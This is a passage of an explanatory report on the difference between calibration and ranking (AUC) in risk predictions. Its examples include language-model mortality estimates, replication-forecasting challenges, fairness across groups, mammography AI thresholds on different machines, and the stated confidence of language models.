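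The models were nearly equal in ranking but not in calibration. Eight were trained with class weighting, which makes errors on the rare class count for more, and their ECE was between 0.234 and 0.291. Balanced weights at this base rate multiply the odds by about 17, which would turn a true risk of 5% into a predicted risk of roughly 47%. The calibration slopes were between 0.91 and 1.20, close to the ideal of 1, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor doesn't change the slope. The other two were foundation models, pretrained on other tabular data and used without class weighting, and their ECE was 0.010.

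Isotonic regression brought every model's ECE to 0.005 or less without altering the ranking. When the researchers retrained two of the weighted models without weights, the ECEs were 0.0031 and 0.0019, so these two would not have needed recalibration if they had been trained that way from the start. Conditions for recalibration were close to ideal because the analysts had outcomes for about 88,000 validation respondents from the same survey, around 5,000 of whom had had a heart attack.

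### A language model's estimates of mortality

A general-purpose language model that estimates risks from a description has no training base rate that anyone can look up. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) 18 facts about each of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for the probability of death in hospital. Of these patients, 86 (19.7%) died. The researchers tried four prompts, with and without worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, and compared the answers with those of an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients in the same hospitals.

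The language model's AUC was between 0.861 and 0.874, compared with 0.913 for XGBoost. The threshold that maximizes the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.16 for XGBoost and between 0.74 and 0.88 for the language model.

For a calibrated assessor, this threshold should be close to the base rate π. Flagging a group of patients with true risk r adds to sensitivity in proportion to r/π and subtracts from specificity in proportion to (1 − r)/(1 − π), so flagging helps only when r is greater than π. XGBoost's threshold is near the 19.7% base rate here, but the language model's thresholds would suit a ward with a mortality rate above 50%.

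Kuo and colleagues ran no calibration analysis and warn that their thresholds are not direct evidence of miscalibration. They are right about thresholds in general, since the best one varies by chance in a sample with 86 deaths. But their sensitivities and specificities show directly that, with the plainest prompt, the model clearly overstated the risk of patients to whom it gave high probabilities of death. It gave 149 patients a probability of 86% or more, and 65 of them (44%) died. It gave 237 patients 50% or more, and 83 of them (35%) died.

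Changing the prompt moved the probabilities much more than the ranking. The share of patients with a stated risk of at least 50% ranged from about 44% to 69%, while the AUC varied by no more than 0.013. The highest share came from a prompt whose worked examples were all patients who had died, which may have raised the model's estimates. A correction fitted to one prompt would therefore be wrong for another. The ChatGPT website also didn't show which version of the model was answering, so a hospital might not notice that the model had changed and its correction no longer fit.

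Recalibration could probably bring these estimates down to the right level, although Kuo and colleagues didn't try it. It would need recorded outcomes from similar patients, and a hospital with a thousand such records can instead train XGBoost on them and also rank patients more accurately.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Replication research tests forecasts of whether a published finding will appear again in new data. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) invited teams to build automated systems that score each research claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. Teams received hundreds of past replication results for training and, for each new claim, details of the paper, the result in question and, where available, its effect size and p-value. They could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and the best set counted. The challenge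 used the Brier score, with a baseline of 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | not reported |
| Replication rate, lowest-scored fifth | about 4 points below the highest | 33% | 29% |
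| Replication rate, highest-scored fifth | about 4 points above the lowest | 78% | 61% |

The first round failed in a way that recalibration could not have fixed. About half of the claims replicated regardless of the score the teams gave them, so perfect recalibration would have changed every score to about 52%, for a Brier score of 0.2496. The teams did beat random numbers, which have an average Brier score of 0.33.

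For the second round, the organisers released the first round's outcomes as extra training data, and every team's best set beat the baseline. The organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, attributes the gain to both better discrimination and better calibration. It also says that "nearly all" models beat 0.25. This result is slightly weaker because choosing the best of three sets after the outcomes are known makes a team look better. The median AUC of 0.66 is still modest. The Center for Open Science said that models would have to score consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts could help evaluate research.

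In the third round, in 2026, only 8 of the 15 teams beat the baseline. The scores still separated claims that replicated from those that did not fairly well, but the highest-scoring claims replicated much less often than their scores implied. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams anchored on the earlier base rates, which were about 10 percentage points higher than this round's 46%. The claims in this round came from a health behaviour project, whereas the earlier ones came from SCORE, a programme on research credibility funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers caution against drawing strong conclusions about calibration from 41 claims.

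A base-rate error explains only some of the decline. If the average forecast is 10 points too high, the Brier score rises by at least 0.01, a fifth of the gap between the baseline and the goal of 0.20. Correcting the base rate from 55% to 46% would lower a 60% forecast to 51% but a 90% forecast only to 86%, so it would not fix the overconfidence at the top of the scale.

The caution about sample size is justified, because with 41 claims the observed replication rate has a standard error of about 8 points. A rate of 46% is therefore compatible with no real change from the earlier rounds. Pooling the forecasts of 15 teams doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all concern the same 41 outcomes.

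Human forecasters make a similar error. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked researchers to forecast replications of 28 well-known studies in social psychology and decision making. The participants first stated their probabilities in a survey and then traded contracts that paid out if a study replicated. The market prices implied that 70% would replicate and the survey 65%, but only 16 of the 28 (57%) did. Both methods were on the right side of 50% for 18 studies. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the survey.

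With so few studies, the 13-point gap between the markets and the outcomes could be due to chance (p = 0.14). But Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data from earlier markets, which overestimated replication by 14 points on average. Subtracting 14 points from the new markets' average would have given 56%, almost exactly the observed rate, and the Brier score would have fallen to about 0.20. A correction learned from other studies would have worked because similar forecasters seem to have made the same mistake about similar research.

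The base rate also depends on the definition of success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports the SCORE replications under thirteen criteria for success, with rates from 28.6% to 74.8% and a median of 49.3%. A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on one criterion could be far off on another.

The probability that a significant finding replicates also depends on the field and on the size of the replication study. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates the distribution of true effects in a field and uses it to convert a finding's p-value into a probability of replication. For a p-value of 0.05 and a replication with the original sample size, that probability ranges from 10% to 25% across three fields. The larger samples that replicators actually used raise the estimated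 replication rates by 30% to 36%. When checked against actual replications, these forecasts had a lower Brier score than prediction markets, and a test found no significant miscalibration. The method uses only p-values and the field's distribution of effects, so much of the markets' accuracy may have come from a base rate.

Good calibration does not help if the target is wrong. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports the human forecasts that SCORE collected for 3,000 papers through prediction markets and structured group discussions. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) describes three AI systems built to predict such expert judgements. The systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from claims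 that didn't.

### Is miscalibration easy to fix?

Manokhin's trials and the heart survey support the common argument that poor calibration is easy to fix in a model with a good AUC. In both, however, the analysts had plenty of outcomes from the population on which they then tested the fix.

Few hospitals are in that position. The study by Kuo and colleagues covered 1,451 patients at three hospitals over six years, or about 80 per hospital per year. If about a fifth of them died, an average hospital in the study would need more than twelve years to record the 200 deaths that *Calibration* recommends for a precise curve. Correcting the intercept alone requires far fewer deaths, but it fixes only a shift that affects everyone. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 5,000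 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and validating the model separately in each hospital would cost too much and take too long.

A correction can also go out of date. Ten-year heart risk calculators are an extreme case, because complete outcomes exist only for people scored at least ten years ago. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a model of heart and metabolic disease developed with data from 1989 to 2005. It overestimated risk in an Australian study from 2004 to 2012, by which time more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. Any correction fitted to the later data will fail in the same way if treatment changes again.

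They mainly object to recalibrating a model without asking why it went wrong. They describe a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A developed it, and Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, the recalibrated model will mislead most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B, where the original would have been right.

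One prostate cancer model was developed from a screening trial that recorded every family history of the disease, including mild cancers in distant elderly relatives. Ordinary clinics tend to note only serious cases in close relatives, so a family history in a clinic's records signals a higher risk than the model assumes. Adjusting the intercept multiplies every man's odds by the same number, so men with a recorded family history would still get risk estimates that were too low compared with other men's. A developer who knows the cause can correct the weight on family history for every clinic that keeps records this way, without a new study in each.

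The argument is strongest for models that many hospitals share. For Hospital B's own patients, the recalibrated model is better in every scenario Swaminathan and colleagues list, except the one where its grading is about to change. They concede that finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack. Their examples also don't show how often a quick recalibration does harm. A hospital that must act now on probabilities that are twenty times too low would do better with a crude correction than with none, as long as it keeps looking for the cause.

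Outcomes can mislead even when they are local and recent, because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat everyone above 25% with a drug that halves the risk, and 20% of the group have a heart attack. An analyst who compares the two figures will conclude that the model is badly calibrated and halve its predictions. Similar patients will then get a prediction of 20%, which is below the treatment threshold, so they will not get the drug and 40% of them will have a heart attack.

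## Errors that fall on particular groups, sites or machines

A correction fitted to a whole population can leave large errors in the groups within it. Suppose an assessor judges 1,000 people in group X and 1,000 in group Y. In each group, 500 people get a probability of 30% and the other 500 get 70%.

| | Positives among people given 30% | Positives among people given 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 200 of 500 (40%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
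| Group Y | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Both groups | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

For the two groups together, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is 0 and recalibration would change nothing. But the assessor understates every risk in X by 10 points and overstates every risk in Y by 10 points. If doctors treat people whose predicted risk is 35% or more, 500 people in X whose true risk is 40% go without treatment. If the threshold is 65%, 500 people in Y whose true risk is 60% are treated when they shouldn't be.

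Comparing the AUCs of the two groups doesn't reveal the problem. The 600 positives and 400 negatives in X form 240,000 pairs, with 120,000 wins and 100,000 ties, so the AUC is 170,000/240,000, or 0.708. Y has 400 positives and 600 negatives, with the same numbers of wins and ties, so its AUC is also 0.708.

### Pairs that cross groups

The AUC for all 2,000 people is 0.700, lower than either group's AUC. A pooled AUC also includes pairs in which the positive case comes from one group and the negative case from the other, so it isn't an average of the group AUCs. Here those pairs are 52% of the total.

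| Positive case from | Negative case from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly, ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 240,000 | 0.708 |
| Y | Y | 240,000 | 0.708 |
| X | Y | 360,000 | 0.667 |
| Y | X | 160,000 | 0.750 |
| Either | Either | 1,000,000 | 0.700 |

If the assessor gave everyone their group's true rate (40% or 80% in X, 20% or 60% in Y), each group's AUC would still be 0.708, but the pooled AUC would rise from 0.700 to 0.750. Errors between groups therefore do affect the pooled AUC, but someone who saw only the 0.700 couldn't tell that there was an error. The 0.750 would overstate how well the assessor ranks people at a hospital that serves only group Y. The AUC there would be 0.708, because knowing which group people belong to doesn't help to rank them within it.

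Researchers who study toxic comments measure the cross-group pairs separately. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares three ways of training a classifier and checks comments that mention each of eight identities, such as "black" or "white". The BPSN AUC pairs toxic comments that don't mention the identity with harmless comments that do. It is low when the classifier treats the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The BNSP AUC pairs harmless comments that don't mention the identity with toxic comments that do.

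Two training methods meant to improve fairness raised the BPSN AUC for all eight identities, but lowered the BNSP AUC for every identity where it was measurable. The AUC within each group didn't change, so the models had not become better at telling toxic from harmless comments within a group. The methods had lowered the scores of comments about an identity relative to other comments.

The effects on calibration were larger. With ordinary training, the ECE was 0.010 for the background comments, but the classifier was significantly miscalibrated for comments mentioning each identity. Giving some comments more weight in training roughly tripled the gaps, to about 0.23 for comments mentioning "white" or "black". The other method, which concentrates on the group with the worst results, removed the gaps by making the classifier badly calibrated for all comments, and the ECE for the background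 comments rose to 0.118.

### Which measures register the error

A fairness check of calibration within groups can still miss the errors in X and Y. The table compares the original probabilities with the corrected ones, which match each group's true rates.

| Measure | Original probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Difference between the groups' AUCs | 0 | 0 |
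| Difference between the groups' ECEs | 0 | 0 |
| Largest difference in error rates at a 50% threshold | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |
| ECE within each group | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average prediction minus base rate, X | −10 points | 0 |
| Average prediction minus base rate, Y | +10 points | 0 |

Each group has an ECE of 0.10, so the difference between them is 0. Because the ECE ignores direction, subtracting one group's ECE from another's hides errors of equal size in opposite directions. The toxicity study calculates its gaps this way. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, and *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, both calculate the ECE within each group, which would expose the error. The average prediction minus the base rate in each group would show its direction.

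The row on error rates uses a measure from *KAISEN*, the larger of the differences between groups in sensitivity and in false positive rate. At a 50% threshold, sensitivity is 67% in X and 75% in Y, and the false positive rate is 25% in X and 33% in Y. Correcting the probabilities doesn't move anyone across the threshold, so the gap stays at 8.3 points.

### One threshold on different X-ray machines

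A model may misjudge the group of people whose images come from one type of machine. Breast screening provides the best evidence, because a programme may apply one threshold to thousands of women whose mammograms come from several makes of machine. In Britain two specialists usually read each mammogram, and the service recalls women for further tests if the images look suspicious.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's system on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% for all cancers that appeared within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the reader.

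Kelly and colleagues then ran the system live at 12 London sites belonging to two of the services, without letting it affect anyone's care. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data when cancers were counted in the same way. But the system would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader. After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds.

| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
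|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than 2 points above the first reader's. Service 1 reached it, but Service 2 was still 5.3 points above. The original thresholds came from data about eight years old. Since then, the services had introduced newer machines, the human readers had become more selective, and the mix of patients had changed. In the older data, the system had already recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% for an older one.

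The live AUC is less certain than the recall rates because it rests on 73 cancers, all found by the screening at the time. Any cancer that the AI spotted and the readers missed therefore counted as a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues also say that the system's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease. They suggest adding a calibration model to help make thresholds consistent across sites.

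In a regional programme in north-east Scotland, researchers found a more extreme problem when they ran a commercial system on mammograms from 55,916 women, taken on a type of machine that nobody had evaluated it on before. Its AUC was 0.95, but at the developer's preset threshold it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set, compared with 5.4% for the first reader. Setting thresholds on local data cut the system's recall rate to 13.0%. It also reduced the number of cancers the system found from 298 to 277, out of the 303 that screening had detected. The first reader found 261.

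The Scottish researchers needed more than one local threshold because the software on the X-ray machines was upgraded during the study. With a single local threshold, the AI's monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it, although the AI had not changed and the first reader's rate hardly had. The researchers therefore set a threshold of 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new.

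Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, set thresholds for three AI systems on one set of Swedish mammograms and applied them to a deliberately mismatched set, assuming that the AI replaced the radiologists. The mismatch had the largest effect when the two sets came from different makes of machine.

| Threshold set on | Applied to | Change in cancers detected | Change in false positive rate |
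|---|---|---|---|
| Philips images | GE images | −13.1% to −32.5% | −39.2% to −78.2% |
| GE images | Philips images | +10.6% to +33.4% | +62.9% to +442% |

The ranges cover the three systems. A 442% rise means more than five times as many false positives. In the other direction, one system would have missed almost a third of the cancers it would have found with the right threshold.

Schurz and colleagues also left out the women with the densest breasts when setting the thresholds. There were so few of them that the AUC didn't change significantly, but the false positive rate in the full population rose by 27% to 35%. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that leaving these women out was harmless.

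### When a new threshold isn't enough

A new threshold fully solves the problem only if the machine changes the scores without changing their order. In the Swedish data, all three systems also had a higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with another AI system in Switzerland. They tested it on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine, including 130 from women with cancer. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold was 23.

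| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at the shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

The separate thresholds cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% overall without lowering the number of cancers found. But on the Philips machine, the system still missed 8 of the 35 cancers, while the human readers had missed 2. Cancers there had a median score of 28, compared with about 75 on the other machines, so many of them were hard to separate from healthy breasts at any threshold. According to an executive of the developer, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and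 colleagues conclude that some machines may have to be used without the AI.

There are three reasons for caution about the Swiss figures. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same mammograms that they used to measure performance, which makes the separate thresholds look better than they would on new mammograms. With only 35 cancers, the 95% interval for the Philips sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%. They also counted only cancers found at screening or within a year, which favours the human readers. In the Swedish data, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 93% with one year of follow-up to 54% with three.

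Other work suggests that ranking may or may not stay stable across settings. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (Rothwell, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared four algorithms that predict future cancers from 112,621 mammograms that looked normal. Three of the four had similar AUCs on Philips and GE machines, but that doesn't show that a given score meant the same risk on both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI systems that detect cancer and got an average AUC of 0.890, but a new study might find an AUC anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960.

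Rothwell and colleagues flagged the women with the highest 4% of scores instead of everyone above a fixed score. If a service applies this rule to each machine separately, a shift in one machine's scores can't change its recall rate. But the rule also recalls the same share of women where cancer is twice as common, so it removes an error caused by the machine and may introduce one caused by differences in the base rate.

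The conditions for such problems are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, the majority of all those in the British screening programme, and found that image processing versions, settings and radiation doses varied. The audit didn't test how AI performs on these machines.

### Small groups

A service that checks every group separately soon has too few cases in some of them. *KAISEN* points out that, for sensitivity, the number of positives in the smaller group matters much more than its total size. One mobile unit in the Scottish study screened 839 women, five of whom had cancer. The AI flagged all five, giving a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% interval from 48% to 100%.

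Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between the AI and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's, and the confidence interval was wide enough that the AI failed the non-inferiority test. Only 21 of these women had cancer, so the difference amounts to one detected cancer.

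They estimate that each group would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening to keep the interval within 5 points either way, and that finding this many would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. That looks too low. Their own data had 876 such cancers among 115,973 women, and at that rate it would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

Combining small groups isn't a safe alternative, because it can hide differences between them. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The model's sensitivity was 80.5% for Black patients, 41 of whom died. Sensitivity varied widely when these patients were also divided by sex and insurance, but one of the smaller groups had only five deaths. Among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", the false positive rate was 28.2% overall and ranged from 21.1% to 37.1% in four smaller groups of 117 to 207 patients.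 The standard error in groups of that size is roughly 3 to 5 points, so chance probably explains part of the range but perhaps not all of it.

Chance can also create a calibration gap between groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that a preliminary analysis of deepfake detectors found significant differences in ECE between groups, but that the analysis had formed its equal-size bins incorrectly. Recalibration had given many videos exactly the same score, and splitting these ties between bins can put too many fakes in one bin and too few in another. With a corrected method, each group's ECE fell by a factor of two to four, and every interval for a difference between groups included zero. The binning error was worst in the smallest groups.

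*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that researchers usually report fairness measures as single numbers even though the measures are noisy estimates. Reporting an interval would have warned readers in each of these cases, except perhaps the deepfake study, where the method itself was biased.

### Skin cancer: similar AUCs, poor calibration

In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) examined the top three models from a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Of the 10,982 test images, 261 showed melanoma. The winning model, ADAE, had an AUC of 0.949 overall, with 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for older people. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference between women and men in the same age band.

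Calibration was a different matter. Dominique and colleagues used a test that Jean Feng and colleagues had published in 2023, which looks for miscalibrated groups without needing a list of them in advance:

1. Part of the data trains extra models to predict where the outcomes will differ from the AI's probabilities.
2. The rest of the data shows whether those predicted differences are real.
3. If they are, the analyst shuffles one feature at a time, such as age or sex, to see which ones the result depends on.

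ADAE failed the test for both overestimating and underestimating risk, with stronger evidence of overestimation. Apart from the predicted probability itself, age was the most important factor in both cases. Melanoma was also more common among the older people (3.4% compared with 1.3%), so a model that didn't allow properly for age would misestimate risk in both age bands while ranking people well within each.

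Like the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, this one doesn't show how large the errors are. The analysts set the tolerance to zero, so with almost 11,000 images even small errors could make a model fail.

A second data set had 603 images, 95 of them melanomas, and recorded skin type. Here too, no difference in AUC between the two lightest skin types was significant at the usual level. This is weak evidence of equal performance, because only 46 images came from people with the lightest type. For people under 65, the third-placed model had an AUC of 0.64 for the lightest skin type and 0.47 for the next, and even that gap wasn't significant. (The paper's discussion says that ADAE ranked people with the lightest type significantly worse. Its results show slightly higher AUCs for that type, with no significant difference.)

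In the same study, ADAE and the second-placed model both had an AUC of 0.949 on the competition images. But with thresholds set to find 95% of melanomas, ADAE raised 3,157 false alarms and the other model raised 2,469.

### Why calibrated scores give unequal error rates

A hospital that corrected the probabilities for X and Y might expect this to make every fairness measure better. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, note that many fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible, and cite a proof that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan published in 2016. The proof concerns three requirements:

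- The probabilities are calibrated within each group.
- Positive cases get the same average probability in both groups.
- Negative cases get the same average probability in both groups.

Let b be a group's base rate, y the average probability given to its positive cases and x the average given to its negative cases. If the group is calibrated, its probabilities add up to its number of positives, so

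b × y + (1 − b) × x = b,

which rearranges to

x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b).

If two groups have different base rates but the same x and y, the equation can hold for both only if y is 1 and x is 0. So all three requirements can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The base rates in X and Y are 60% and 40%, and correcting the probabilities makes the averages much less equal.

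| Average probability | Positives in X | Positives in Y | Negatives in X | Negatives in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 57% | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| Corrected probabilities | 67% | 50% | 50% | 33% |

After the correction, people in X who will stay well get the same average probability as people in Y who will fall ill. An auditor who measured fairness by these averages would prefer the original probabilities, even though they were wrong for everyone.

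Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result for decisions made with a threshold. Counting the flagged cases gives

false positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another, and a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 10% in both. The false positive rate must then be 14.7% in the first group and 7.3% in the second. Healthy people in the group with more disease are twice as likely to get a false alarm, although a positive result means the same thing in both groups.

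Both results allow a model to be calibrated in every group, so neither excuses miscalibration. They show that someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most. Neher and Wolfson say that the choice depends on the clinical use and the type of disparity, and they concentrate on calibration. That makes sense when patients and doctors read the probability itself. The case for equal error rates is stronger when false alarms do serious harm, because healthy people in the higher-risk group bear more of that harm.

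Calibration within groups is also not enough on its own, since a model could achieve it by giving everyone their group's base rate. An evaluation therefore needs the AUC within each group as well.

### Multicalibration and its costs

Multicalibration requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed it in 2017. A woman of 45 may belong to the groups "women", "under 50" and "women under 50" at once. The basic method works as follows:

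1. Choose the groups and a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points.
2. For each group and each level of stated probability, compare the average prediction with the share of positives.
3. Where the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift those predictions by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat until no such gap is left, since a correction for one group may disturb another.

Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of people it affects times the square of the gap. For X and Y there are four shifts of 10 points, each affecting a quarter of the people. Each shift lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, so together they lower it from 0.21 to 0.20. Because the score can't fall below 0, the process must end, provided the method ignores groups below some minimum size.

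The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 32 combinations, and ten levels of probability make that 320 cells. With 100 people in each, the analyst needs 32,000 people, even if they are spread evenly. In breast screening, 100 women would include only about one case of cancer. Dominique and colleagues say that methods of this kind typically need at least tens of thousands of cases, and they chose Feng's test partly because it needs fewer. But the test only detects miscalibration and doesn't correct it.

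The guarantee also covers only the listed groups, and only if somebody has recorded who belongs to them. Kelly and colleagues found that British screening sites collected demographic data inconsistently and called for better records of ethnicity. The corrected model may use group membership directly. Two people with the same original figure of 30% would then get 40% if they belonged to X and 20% if they belonged to Y, which some people would consider unfair in itself.

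That objection is weak when the groups are machines. A screening service can usually read the make and software version from each image file, and no patient is wronged if the AI uses them. The separate thresholds in Scotland and Switzerland are a crude version of this correction, because they adjust one decision for each machine or software version, whereas multicalibration would adjust every probability.

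## Stated confidence of language models compared with that of people

A language model that answers a question and adds "80% sure" is forecasting whether its answer is right. Each answer is a case, positive if it is right, and the base rate is the model's accuracy. Psychologists call answering the question the type 1 task and judging confidence in the answer the type 2 task. The type 2 AUC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Calibration means, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

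*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives an extreme example of how discrimination and calibration can differ. Someone who states 100% confidence for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one has a type-2 AUC of 1 but is wildly overconfident. Someone who gets 60% of answers right and always states 60% is well calibrated, but their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

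### Two confidences from one model

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A researcher can measure the model's confidence in an answer by the probability of the token that contains it, or by asking the model how sure it is. The two methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the stated confidence of a language model and people in a puzzle game. A person who could see the target pattern described a piece in words, and GPT-4.1 chose a piece from images of 24 similar ones and placed it. It chose correctly in 53.4% of 554 placements. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen piece, and separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be the one described. They also tried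 temperature scaling on the token probabilities. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Confidence signal | Average confidence | Type-2 AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 97.3% | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Token probability after temperature scaling | 53.1% | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Stated belief | 54.7% | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |
| 53.4% for every placement | 53.4% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.249 |

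The token probabilities and the stated beliefs separate right placements from wrong ones about equally well, and the small differences between their AUCs are not statistically significant. But a user who took the token probabilities literally would expect 97 correct placements in 100 and get 53, while the stated beliefs match the actual accuracy on average.

Stating the belief removed the huge overconfidence, but Poelitz and colleagues are too generous in describing the stated beliefs as well calibrated. If the 554 placements fell into ten equal groups, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.05, and the measured value is three times that. The Brier score is also slightly worse than the score for saying 53.4% every time, because the calibration error outweighs the modest discrimination.

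Users need that discrimination to tell correct placements from wrong ones. In a second experiment, 210 people judged recorded placements. One group read only the model's original messages and accepted 79% of the correct placements and 78% of the wrong ones. Three other groups read altered messages, and a fifth read the original messages and also saw the model's board.

| Message | Correct placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted |
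|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| Original, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, plus a doubt added to about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, plus a doubt added whenever the model's own belief was spread widely | 60% | 50% |

Doubts helped a great deal when researchers who knew the answers chose which placements to attach them to. When doubts were attached according to the model's uncertainty, people rejected many more correct placements but only a few more wrong ones than with the description alone. GPT-4.1 was right on 36% of the harder placements used in this experiment, and the type-2 AUC of its stated belief on them was 0.5, which is chance level.

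Vaguer instructions made GPT-4.1 and two newer models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, spread their confidence more widely. Adding look-alike pieces hardly changed the spread, even though it raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. Instead, the models tended to move their confidence from the right piece to a single look-alike.

Token probabilities have another weakness in models that reason before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. In GPT-4o and two Llama models, they found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were usually a little worse calibrated.

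Stated confidence can also be inconsistent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports how much confidence models gave to each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they totaled about 198% to 315% when the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, and about 135% to 243% when they presented it as the user's. Someone who asks only about the answer the model chose won't see this inconsistency.

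### Experts who know which predictions to trust

Language models and human experts predict the results of experiments with similar accuracy, but they differ in how well they know when they are right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about the results of studies in biology, physics and chemistry that appeared after March 2025. Fifteen language models, working without web access, got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts, who answered questions in their own subfields, got about 20%.

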